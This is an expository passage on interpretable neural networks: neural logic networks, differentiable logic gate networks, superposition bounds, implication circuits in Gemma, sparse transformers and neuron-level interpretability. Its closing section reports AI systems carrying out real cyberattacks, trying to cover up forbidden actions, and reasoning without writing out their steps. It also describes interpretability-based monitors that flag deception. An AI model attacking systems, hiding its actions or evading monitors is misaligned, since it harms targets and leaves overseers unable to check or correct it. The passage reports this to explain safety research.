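With 40% of the transitions, the network also found the true rules, apart from some that other rules made redundant. The best of the other methods on the first two models was NN-LFIT, which trains an ordinary network and then translates it into rules. It did better with 8% of the transitions, but exceeded the five-hour time limit on the two larger models. In Perreault and colleagues' table, LF1T, which learns rules without a neural network, also reached 100% on fission yeast with 80% of the transitions, although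 they write that no other method did.

High accuracy does not guarantee the right rules. In one run on budding yeast with too little data, the network replaced two rules for gene 9 with one that was too general. The true rules keep gene 9 on if gene 6 is off, gene 7 is on, and either gene 10 is on or gene 11 is off. The learned rule omits the condition on genes 10 and 11, so it applies in 128 more of the 4,096 possible states. Another rule already turns gene 9 on in half of those, so the error changes the predicted value of gene 9 in only 64 states. A test on a small sample could easily miss this, but a biologist reading the rule would misunderstand what controls the gene.

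### Accuracy and the length of the rules

Real-world data may not follow short rules. Perreault and colleagues compared their network with two other readable designs. RRL has similar AND and OR neurons but adds up weighted rules in its last layer, and an optimal decision diagram is a generalised decision tree. The table gives average F1 scores on records held back from training, the number of rules, and the average number of conditions per rule. The F1 score combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives found, and a perfect score is 100.

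| Data | Neural Logic Network | RRL | Decision diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| tic-tac-toe | 100 (8 rules of 3) | 100 (314 of 2.0) | 83.9 (30 of 4.9) |
| Monk's second problem | 79.2 (19 of 5.7) | 95.3 (101 of 2.1) | 66.7 (17 of 4.7) |
| chronic kidney disease | 98.1 (7 of 2.5) | 98.9 (35 of 1.1) | 97.7 (3 of 1.7) |
| wine | 94.4 (29 of 5.5) | 95.6 (39 of 1.1) | 95.9 (4 of 2.3) |
| adult income | 65.4 (69 of 22.5) | 80.3 (2,855 of 4.0) | 60.5 (6 of 2.6) |

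The network found exactly the eight winning lines in tic-tac-toe from finished boards labelled only by whether X had won. RRL predicted just as well but used about 40 times as many rules.

An earlier run on the same game found the three rows and three columns, but for each diagonal it learned a different kind of rule, that X has won if the diagonal has no O on it. This was true of every finished board in the data. It isn't a rule of the game, since an empty board has no O on either diagonal and X hasn't won. Anyone applying learned rules to new cases therefore needs to know what kinds of cases the data contained.

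Monk's second problem is an artificial puzzle whose answer is that exactly two of six attributes have their first value. Expressing this as if-then rules takes 15 rules with six conditions each, one rule for every pair of attributes. The Neural Logic Network found 53% of these rules, while RRL found none, although it predicted far better.

Some simple relations are very hard to express as rules. Another dataset records which way a balance tips, which depends on weight times distance on each side. A Neural Logic Network could represent this relation only by listing all 625 combinations of values.

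On the income data, the network's rules contain roughly 1,560 conditions, while the decision diagram contains about 14. The diagram scores five points lower, but someone who intends to read the model might well prefer the diagram. On the wine data, the diagram is both the shortest and the most accurate of the three models.

Counting rules and conditions is only a substitute for testing how well people can read them, and the count depends on what a rule may contain. Perreault and colleagues trained a network to detect attacks on computer systems and obtained 24 rules, compared with 37 from an older method called Logical Analysis of Data. But each of the network's rules can accept any of several values for an attribute. A rule that accepts four values for each of two attributes would take 16 rules in the older method. The network's rules scored higher on the training data (99.7 against 95.9)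 but lower on test data that included 16 new types of attack (81.4 against 84.8).

### Sixteen gates in one neuron

A Neural Logic Network fixes in advance which neurons compute AND and which compute OR. Differentiable logic gate networks, which Felix Petersen and colleagues introduced in 2022, learn this as well. Each neuron has two inputs. Two inputs have four combinations of truth values, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible truth tables, and the neuron has to end up with one of them. Brändle, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *From MNIST to ImageNet*, list a formula for each, including these:

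| Gate | Formula |
|---|---|
| A AND B | ab |
| A OR B | a + b − ab |
| A XOR B | a + b − 2ab |
| if A then B | 1 − a + ab |
| A (passes the first input on) | a |

Wang's gate with inhibitory links computes the same XOR formula. The formula for "if A then B" is 1 minus the penalty that a Hopfield network assigns to breaking the rule.

During training, the neuron outputs a weighted average of all 16 gates:

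output = p₁f₁(a, b) + p₂f₂(a, b) + … + p₁₆f₁₆(a, b), with pᵢ = e^(wᵢ) / (e^(w₁) + … + e^(w₁₆)).

The formula for pᵢ, called softmax, turns any 16 numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Backpropagation adjusts the numbers wᵢ. After training, the program keeps only the gate with the largest share.

If a neuron weights all 16 gates equally, its output is 0.5 whatever the inputs are, because every gate has an opposite among the 16, such as AND and NAND. Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, attribute the difficulty of training deep networks to this cancellation. With random starting values, the signal that backpropagation sends through 40 layers shrinks to about 10⁻³⁴.

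The common remedy is to start every neuron as a gate that passes on its first input, A. That gate's number starts at 5 and the other 15 numbers start at 0, so its share is e⁵ / (e⁵ + 15), or about 0.91. The neuron then outputs 0.95 if A is true and 0.05 if A is false. About 1.6% of the signal remains after one path through 40 such layers, which is small but usable.

### When rounding picks the wrong gate

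Rüttgers and colleagues give an example in which rounding changes what a neuron does. After training, the neuron has a share of 0.4 for "A", 0.3 for "B" and 0.3 for "A OR B":

| A | B | Trained output | Rounded to "A" | A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The trained neuron behaves most like OR, but the program replaces it with "A" because that gate has the largest single share. B then has no effect. Someone who read the finished circuit correctly would still be wrong about what training had found.

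Their solution is to learn the four entries of the truth table directly, so each neuron needs four numbers instead of 16. In the example, the learned entries are 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1, which round to 0, 1, 1 and 1, the truth table for OR. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, a network of this kind that was 20 times deeper matched the original design's best result after 26,000 training steps instead of 222,000. In a convolutional network (one that applies the same small circuits across the whole image) at five times the usual depth, the new design's accuracy after rounding was more than 1.3 times the original's. Before rounding, the two designs differed by only a few percentage points, so most of the gap came from rounding.

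Gerlach, Gerlach and colleagues (2026), in *WARP Logic Neural Networks*, use a different set of four numbers. They represent truth values by 1 and −1, and the gate outputs the sign of

θ₁ + θ₂u + θ₃v + θ₄uv.

They give (0, 0, 0, 1) as XOR and (−½, ½, ½, ½) as AND. But the first is XOR only if −1 means true, and the second is AND only if 1 means true, so under either encoding one of the two examples is a different gate.

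Both four-number designs extend to larger gates. A six-input gate has 2⁶⁴ possible truth tables (about 18 billion billion), too many for a softmax, but each table has only 64 entries. The rounding loss tends to grow with gate size, but Gerlach and colleagues reduce it by adding random noise during training.

Another option is to use the rounded gates throughout training and treat them as smooth only when calculating the adjustments. An, Kim and colleagues (2026) do this in *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks*. The trained network is already the final circuit, so there is no rounding loss.

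### Depth, width and wiring

Gate networks can classify a million small images per second on one processor core, according to Rüttgers and colleagues. Their accuracy on harder images is still well below that of the best ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten categories such as ships and dogs, the strongest result that Rüttgers and colleagues cite is 85% accuracy with just under 29 million gates.

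In the original design, the program wires the neurons at random and never changes the links. An and colleagues found that adding layers to such a network brings little benefit, even when training is stable. The random links soon connect each early gate to almost every output, so the corrections from different outputs dilute or cancel one another. In their alternative, each gate takes one input from the gate in the same position in the previous layer and the other directly from the image. Training selects the image input from 32 candidates.

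| Data | Gates per layer | Layers | Random wiring | An and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12,000 | 4 | 50.6% | 53.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12,000 | 150 | 47.9% | 56.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 128,000 | 80 | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 128,000 | 80 | 26.2% | 30.6% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 8,000 | 100 | 97.1% | 98.3% |

Depth now helps a little, with 146 extra layers adding about three percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. More freedom in the wiring does not always help. When An and colleagues also made each gate's link to the previous layer selectable from 32 candidates, accuracy at 50 layers fell from 56.1% to 55.1%.

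Widening a layer can make its circuits more alike. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, compared the small circuits in a convolutional network by counting the truth-table entries in which their gates differ. Two circuits in the first layer differed in 3.05 entries on average when the layer had 128 circuits, but in only 1.86 when it had 512, and accuracy levelled off. Park and colleagues keep the circuits more varied by adding gates that choose which group of circuits to use for each image. A reader then has fewer near-copies to examine, but also has to work out which group is active.

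Brändle and colleagues tested how many categories a gate network can handle. On artificial data with 2,000 categories, a large gate network still did better than an ordinary network. On real photographs, it came close to the ordinary network with up to 100 categories but fell behind with more. One likely reason is that six layers of two-input gates can connect an output to at most 2⁶ = 64 inputs, while each photograph supplied 9,216.

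### Learning from an ordinary network

Networks for tabular data can learn their gates, links and input cut-offs together. In *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, Suh and Jha (2026) alternate between two training phases. One adjusts the gates and cut-offs while the links stay fixed, and the other adjusts the links while the gates stay fixed. To keep the search manageable, the program limits each neuron to eight candidate gates and each of its inputs to eight possible links.

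Such networks often score lower than ordinary ones, so Suh and Jha train an ordinary network first and use it as a teacher. A patient's record says only "disease" or "no disease", but the teacher might give a probability of 0.7, which tells the logic network that the case is a close one. The logic network minimises

αT² × (difference from the teacher's probabilities) + (1 − α) × (error on the true labels),

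where α sets the teacher's influence and a higher T makes its probabilities less extreme. On 20 public datasets, this raised accuracy by up to 15%, with gains that varied by dataset, and some logic networks did better than their teachers. The finished network needs no more gates than before in any important degree, and nobody needs the teacher again.

The logic network does not explain the teacher, because the two networks may agree on most cases for different reasons. A doctor who wants the rules to explain a decision should therefore use the logic network itself to make it. Other researchers have instead compiled a trained network directly into AND and NOT gates, after restricting its internal values to a few levels. Suh and Jha note that this process reduces accuracy.

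### Exact circuits and readable rules

After rounding, every neuron in a gate network computes a known truth table exactly, and an engineer can build the same circuit in hardware. But reading 29 million gates at one per second would take about 11 months without a break, and the reader would also have to remember how the gates fit together.

The individual parts can be simple. An and colleagues examined a 100-layer circuit and found that 88.4% of its gates just pass on the value from the previous layer, while 11.4% combine it with a value from the image. Each output therefore comes from a chain of about 11 real operations, which a person could write as a longer version of a nested formula such as ((p OR q) AND r) OR s. One such formula is easy to follow, but the 100-layer network in their accuracy tests has 12,000 of them, or 1,200 for each category.

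The network also makes its final decision by counting rather than by applying a rule. It adds up the active outputs for each category and picks the category with the most. If "ship" gets 700 and "dog" gets 690, no single formula explains the decision. A person could check the arithmetic and still not know which features of the picture led the network to choose "ship".

Because the circuit is exact, a computer program can still, in principle, answer questions that a person can't, such as whether changing one pixel can ever change the classification of an image from ship to dog. These are satisfiability problems, so the program may not finish in a reasonable time on a circuit this large.

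The eight rules for tic-tac-toe are exact and readable. RRL's rules for the same game are shorter, but there are more than 300 of them, and the reader must also take their weights into account. Rule length alone is therefore a poor guide to readability. The reader also needs few rules, a simple way of combining them, and inputs with familiar meanings.

### What learned inputs mean

Each input to an image circuit has a precise meaning, such as "the red value of this pixel is above one quarter". That is a proposition, but hardly anyone thinks about photographs in such terms. Medical records offer more familiar ones. Perreault and colleagues trained five networks on 400 patient records, merged them and found four rules that classify every record correctly. A patient has chronic kidney disease if any of these hold:

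- There is albumin in the urine, haemoglobin is below 14.9 and packed cell volume is below 48.3.
- The red blood cells are abnormal, haemoglobin is below 14.9 and packed cell volume is below 48.3.
- The patient has diabetes.
- The red blood cells are abnormal, the pus cells are normal, blood pressure is below 77.4, sodium is below 143 and packed cell volume is above 51.3.

A doctor would object to the rule about diabetes, since many people with diabetes have healthy kidneys. The rule holds in this dataset only because of which patients it includes. Perreault and colleagues warn that perfect results on such a small dataset do not prove the rules are correct. Readability is useful here because a numeric network could have learned the same shortcut without anyone noticing.

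The rules can also suggest the wrong direction of cause and effect. Damaged kidneys leak albumin into the urine, but the rule has albumin as its condition and the disease as its conclusion. Perreault and colleagues point out that an AND neuron can represent either the causes of an effect or the effects of a cause, and the network doesn't show which.

Training set the haemoglobin cut-off at 14.9 because that value, combined with the other conditions, separated these patients well. Many healthy adults have a value below 14.9, so "haemoglobin is below 14.9" should not be read as "the patient is anaemic". On the same records, RRL learned cut-offs of 13.0 and 12.5. Training sets the cut-off and the rule together, so a hospital that replaced 14.9 with its own definition of anaemia would be using a different, untested rule.

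The network's cut-off is gradual, which the printed rule doesn't show. The network computes the truth of "x is above B" as 1 / (1 + e^(−α(x − B))), where training sets both the cut-off B and the sharpness α. If α were 10, a haemoglobin value of 14.7 would make "below 14.9" true to a degree of only 0.88.

Designers still want to learn cut-offs because a network can then work with fewer of them. Gerlach and colleagues found that a network trained on particle physics data reached about 70% accuracy with five learned cut-offs per measurement, but needed about 20 when the cut-offs were chosen from the distribution of the data alone. Fewer cut-offs mean fewer propositions to read, but each one has a meaning specific to the task.

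Missing values also change the meaning of a proposition. For each rule, a Neural Logic Network learns the probability that a missing value would have met the condition. Suppose a hospital measures albumin in everyone except patients who are obviously ill. The network could learn that a missing result usually means albumin is present. It would then also treat "There is albumin in the urine" as largely true for a healthy patient whose sample the laboratory had lost.

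## How ordinary trained networks carry logical relations

The designers of gate networks and Neural Logic Networks decide in advance what kind of operation a neuron can perform. Many numeric networks handle "if", "and" and "or" well without this choice, so the logical relations must be somewhere in their numbers.

### What exactly is opaque

Nothing in a numeric network is secret. Anyone with a copy can print every weight, record every neuron's value for a given input and repeat the whole calculation. d'Avila Garcez and Odense call such networks opaque because it is generally very difficult to understand why they produced a certain output. Wang asks what their neurons and links represent. The missing answer to Wang's question largely explains the difficulty, because two conventions are absent:

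- No encoding map covers the hidden neurons. The designer decides that an output neuron at 0.9 means "malignant", but nobody has decided what a hidden neuron at 0.9 means.
- No convention covers the weights. A weight of 0.9 may help to compute an AND, an OR or a count, or it may never affect the output, depending on the bias and the other weights into the same neuron.

Opacity in this sense is different from size. A trained network with ten hidden neurons can be opaque even though it fits on a page, whereas a circuit with 29 million gates is too big to read even though each gate has a known truth table.

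Researchers can propose the missing map after training, but they then have to test it, because an unrestricted map can make any network encode anything. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this work, distinguishes six levels of claims about a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents. A claim near the bottom is that a program can detect the property from the network's activity. A claim near the top explains the network's computation, and supporting it requires changing the feature and measuring the effect on the output. The difference matters because a feature that is easy to describe in words may play no part in what the network does.

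### Are numeric networks bad at logic?

A truth table is a function with finitely many inputs, which Wang overlooks in arguing that function approximators are "not good at" representing logic or reasoning with it. If a network's output is always within 0.4 of the correct 0 or 1, rounding it gives the exact truth table.

d'Avila Garcez and Odense also cite a proof that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are equivalent to a version of first-order logic that can express majorities. Some ordinary networks even guarantee a rule that Wang's model does not. A network that sorts animals by their number of legs usually ends in a softmax layer and picks the category with the largest output, so (ties aside) exactly one category wins, whatever the weights are. In Wang's model, "two legs" and "four legs" can both be at 1.

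*A Implies B* (2024) also provides direct evidence from propositional problems. Three-layer transformers trained on one type of short problem solved it almost perfectly, and three general language models, given a few worked examples, got between 70% and 86% right. Those language models are now small and old, and much weaker than the systems that solve open problems in mathematics.

Wang's claim is therefore wrong about reasoning, but it holds up much better as a claim about representing rules in a form people can read. The three-layer networks with nearly perfect scores had a less orderly structure than the language models that made more mistakes.

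### Many ANDs in few neurons

Trained networks may be hard to read partly because they save neurons by sharing them among logical relations. Suppose a network has 1,000 propositions as inputs, and later layers may need the AND of any two. A neuron computes one AND exactly if it has two links of weight 1 and a bias of −1, and outputs its total when that is positive and 0 otherwise. There are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, so using a separate neuron for each would add 499,500 neurons to the one per proposition that a readable design already needs.

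*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a way for many AND operations to share neurons. Each neuron has links of weight 1 from a random selection of the inputs and a bias of −1, so it outputs the number of its inputs that are true, minus 1 (or 0 if none are). To compute A AND B, a later layer averages the outputs of the neurons that have links from both A and B. If A and B are both true, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. If only one of them is true and few other propositions are true, most of these neurons output 0.

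An example shows how much this can save. If each of 1,000 inputs has a one-in-ten chance of a link to each of 10,000 neurons, then each neuron has about 100 inputs, and each pair of inputs shares about 100 neurons.

| Which propositions are true | Average output for "A AND B" | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 1 | 1 |
| A and C only | about 0.1 | 0 |
| C and D only | about 0.01 | 0 |
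| A and four others, but not B | about 0.4 | 0 |
| A and ten others, but not B | about 1 | 0 |

As long as at most two propositions are true at once, a cut-off of 0.5 separates the true ANDs from the false ones. The chance that a random wiring fails for even one of the 499,500 pairs is below one in a hundred million, so a fiftieth of the neurons is enough.

In the last row, many propositions are true, and the false AND averages as much as a true one. Hänni and colleagues therefore assume sparse inputs, with at most s of the m propositions true at once, where s is fixed and much smaller than m. This assumption is plausible for language, since a sentence mentions very few of the things it could mention. It would not suit a rule base in which half the propositions are usually true.

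A reader could learn little from any single neuron in such a network. Each neuron takes part in about 5,000 ANDs, and its only accurate label is "at least two of these 100 propositions are true". Removing a neuron would also change very little, because each AND depends on about 100 of them.

Researchers say a network like this uses superposition, meaning it represents more features than it has dimensions (here, neurons). They call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Superposition and polysemantic neurons often occur together, but Shi and colleagues point out that a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. If the features' directions are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons, each neuron responds to several features even though the network has enough dimensions for all of them.

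### What the theorems guarantee

In the published results, the value read off for every AND is within an error ε of the correct 0 or 1 on every permitted input. The table leaves out constants and most logarithmic factors. Here m is the number of input propositions and m′ is the number of ANDs the network has to compute.

| Result | Task | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| one neuron per AND | all pairs, no error | m(m − 1)/2 |
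| Hänni and colleagues, each input separate | all pairs, error ε | 1/ε² |
| Hänni and colleagues, inputs also in superposition | all pairs, error ε | √m/ε² |

For the last case, the abstract of their paper gives the larger figure of m^(2/3), while the theorem itself gives √m.

These formulas describe how the number of neurons grows, but they are a poor guide to how many are needed. In the proof for separate inputs, the number of neurons is proportional to (log m)⁸/ε². With natural logarithms, a constant of 1 and an error of 0.1, 1,000 propositions would need more than 500 million neurons, about a thousand times as many as one per pair. On the same assumptions, sharing neurons takes fewer than one per pair only above roughly 400,000 propositions. The example with 10,000 neurons does better because it allows only two true propositions and tolerates errors of almost 0.5.

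An error of 0.1 does little harm at the end of a calculation, but errors build up when one AND feeds another. Hänni and colleagues add layers that correct these errors. A network with d neurons per layer can then emulate a sparse logic circuit that has a great many layers, with about d^1.5 gates in each. For 10,000 neurons per layer, that is about a million gates per layer, again leaving out logarithmic factors.

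They also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights almost certainly represents all the ANDs before any training. So a researcher who can read "A AND B" from a network's neurons has not yet shown that the network uses it, because an untrained network could pass the same test.

### The lower limit

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, ask how much sharing is possible. They argue mainly by counting parameter settings. A type of network that can compute any chosen list of ANDs needs a different setting for each list, because two lists with the same setting would give the same outputs.

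Suppose the list has 1,000 ANDs chosen from the 499,500 pairs. There are close to 499,500 to the power of 1,000 possible lists, and telling them apart takes about 18,900 bits. With eight bits per parameter, the network needs at least 2,367 parameters. If these fill a single square table of weights, it needs at least 49 neurons.

In general, a network that computes m′ ANDs needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons and m′ log m′ parameters. Adler and Shavit show that essentially the same limit applies even when the network may make some mistakes. They also construct a network that comes close to it, with about √m′ × log m′ neurons and no errors, as long as the number of true inputs stays below a fixed number. The figures in the table can be smaller because they are for one fixed task, while the limit covers any list of ANDs a user might choose.

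The limit means that n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. They can store far more, because a network that only stores m′ features, without computing new ones, may need as few as log m′ neurons.

Sparse inputs seem to be essential. Adler and Shavit note that computing the ANDs in a single layer with even slightly fewer neurons than ANDs, without assuming sparse inputs, would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, which concerns how fast any program can solve a certain search problem.

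Giving each relation its own neuron takes far more neurons than the lower limit. For a million ANDs, this readable design needs a million neurons, while the limit (with a constant of 1 and logarithms to base 2) is about 4,500. The gap in information is much smaller, since a plain list of 1,000 pairs takes about 19 bits per pair, or 19,000 bits, which is almost exactly the minimum. Superposition therefore saves neurons but can't make the rules themselves any shorter. It doesn't always save links either. In the example with 10,000 neurons, the shared design has about a million incoming links, the same as one neuron per pair.

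### Circuits for implication in language models

*A Implies B* tests whether trained networks carry out logical steps in a form that people can follow. It uses problems with two rules and three facts. In one, the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", the facts are that A is true, B is false and D is true, and the model has to find the truth value of C. For each problem, the model has to write a short proof followed by "true", "false" or "undetermined".

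The experiments focus on the first word of the proof, which should be "A" here, or "D" if the question asks about E instead. The researchers run the model on both versions, copy one component's output from the second run into the first, and measure how far the model's preference shifts from "A" to "D". A large shift shows that the component carries information about the question. To confirm that the components they found are sufficient, they replace everything else and check that the answer stays much the same.

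Most of these components are attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one word to another. In Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google with about nine billion parameters, they fall into four families:

| Step | Example | Where its attention goes, on average |
|---|---|---|
| find the relevant rule | layer 19, head 11 | over 85% on the conclusion of that rule |
| pass the rule on | layer 23, head 6 | around 50% on the letter in the question |
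| find the relevant fact | layer 26, head 12 | around 60% on the sentence with that fact |
| choose the first word | layer 30, head 9 | about 80% on the correct letter |

Mistral-7B and the larger Gemma-2-27B have similar but not identical families of attention heads. Gemma-2-27B also has heads for the logical operator, though the analysis of this model is partial because of the computation required. The neurons outside the attention heads mostly had little effect.

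These steps are readable, but they differ from Wang's model in an important way. The rule "A or B implies C" is in the prompt, and no weight in Gemma stands for it. The weights hold a procedure for applying a rule of this form to whatever letters the prompt contains. The procedure also works backwards from the question. Most of the circuit becomes active only after the question has appeared, whereas Wang's model derives conclusions as soon as the facts arrive.

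The three-layer networks link the same operations in subtler ways and combine processing the facts with writing the proof. Accurate reasoning evidently doesn't require separate, nameable steps. The results cover only one type of problem, and the percentages show where a head gets its information but don't fully describe what it computes.

### Training a network to have few links

Shared neurons can make a network hard to read, and one remedy is to limit how many links each neuron can have. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains nonzero.

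They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it with every other component fixed at its average value. These parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

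The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and nine links:

1. One neuron is positive for either kind of opening quotation mark. It computes an OR.
2. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, and copies the value of the second to the end of the string.
4. The model predicts a double mark if the copied value is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

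The second neuron has a positive and a negative state, like a neuron in Wang's model, but its negative state means "single" rather than "false". Gao and colleagues had to discover this meaning because nobody had chosen it.

In a second circuit, reading the links revealed an error that tests on short lists alone would have missed. The circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough, when it should count the brackets that are still open. Two open brackets in 40 symbols give an average of 0.05, the same as one open bracket in 20. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way.

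Gao and colleagues examined only three circuits by hand. They chose ones that looked simple, and each took about a day of work. The quotation circuit uses nine of the 41 links between its main components and the rest of the network, so a reader who starts from the wiring has to work out what the other 32 do. Sparser models are also less capable at a given size. Larger models can be both sparser and more capable, but keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. Gao and colleagues call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

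They have also begun to train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each layer's activity between the two. The sparse model could then help explain the ordinary one, but the results so far are preliminary.

### Single neurons in large models

Other researchers now doubt that neurons in ordinary models mix unrelated jobs as much as most of the field had assumed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) counts a neuron's positive and negative values as separate "poles" and estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in the model it examined.

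Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing to the way neurons develop during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it mixed unrelated things. Cammarata warns against treating the 90% figure as precise, since it depends on what counts as one job and how many weak responses the researcher includes.

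*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed with measurements on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Automated research agents wrote a short description of each neuron they studied, and a second model used it to predict whether the neuron would respond to a passage. Its predictions were right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This test is fairly easy because the description "ships" would pass even if the neuron responded only to shipwrecks. In a harder test, the second model used the description to simulate a neuron's strong activations word by word. Replacing the real values with these simulated ones repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely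 polysemantic.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, repeated the first measurement on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed for each word or word fragment is about 20 times as high in the largest, so a reader has more neurons to follow.

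*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both when the text is about the password cracker John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but its output has one clear meaning. In logical terms, it is the shared conclusion of two rules with unrelated conditions.

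### From neurons to the relations between them

Even if every neuron were labeled, a reader still wouldn't know the rules. The label "adds John" is correct, but it doesn't show which conditions lead to John. Shone and Dunlap also found that facts are spread out, so a researcher usually has to alter many neurons before the model answers wrongly. Most of these neurons represent something related to the fact, so a reader can interpret them, but no single link holds the fact. In Wang's model, by contrast, the builder can delete a rule by removing one composite link.

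The problem is worse where neurons are polysemantic. *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the example of two neurons that each represent five features. The single weight between them governs all 25 connections between their features, so changing one connection changes the others.

Even perfectly clean neurons can have misleading links. In a transformer, neurons in different layers are linked only indirectly, through a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. Each neuron adds a pattern of numbers to this list, and later neurons take weighted sums of it. To find the effective link between two neurons, a researcher multiplies each number the first neuron adds by the second neuron's weight for that position in the list, then adds up the products.

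When there are more features than numbers in the list, some of these effective links are accidental. For example, three features, "hair", "night pain" and "pyrite", might share a list of only two numbers. Spaced as far apart as possible, they are 120° from each other, and the cosine of 120° is −0.5. A "mammal" neuron that reads "hair" with a strength of 1 then also reads "pyrite" with a strength of −0.5. The wiring seems to hold a rule that pyrite counts against being a mammal. This does no harm as long as no text is about both pyrite and mammals, so training may never remove it.

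Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study such accidental connections in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, defining them as interactions between readable components that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Anthropic had earlier found that many connections between features in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of words and word fragments, because the connected features were never active together. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer small enough to examine its connections individually, and scored each connection by how much it affects the output and whether the effect helps. Separating the real rules from the accidental ones therefore requires both the network's weights and data about how it behaves.

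*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which was not true of the ordinary models in the comparison. Weights of zero need no explanation. So far, the evidence for readable neurons extends to large ordinary models, while the evidence for readable links comes mainly from small models trained to have few links.

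### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain networks completely by splitting them into understandable components and describing how these interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind, described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

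Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but most of the reasons concern urgency. AI systems have already carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable check. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

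Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have made more progress. Anthropic already uses them for some of its monitoring, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Such a monitor describes what is active in the network at one moment, much as the neuron states in Wang's model show the current facts. It may flag a deceptive answer long before anyone works out which mechanism produced it.
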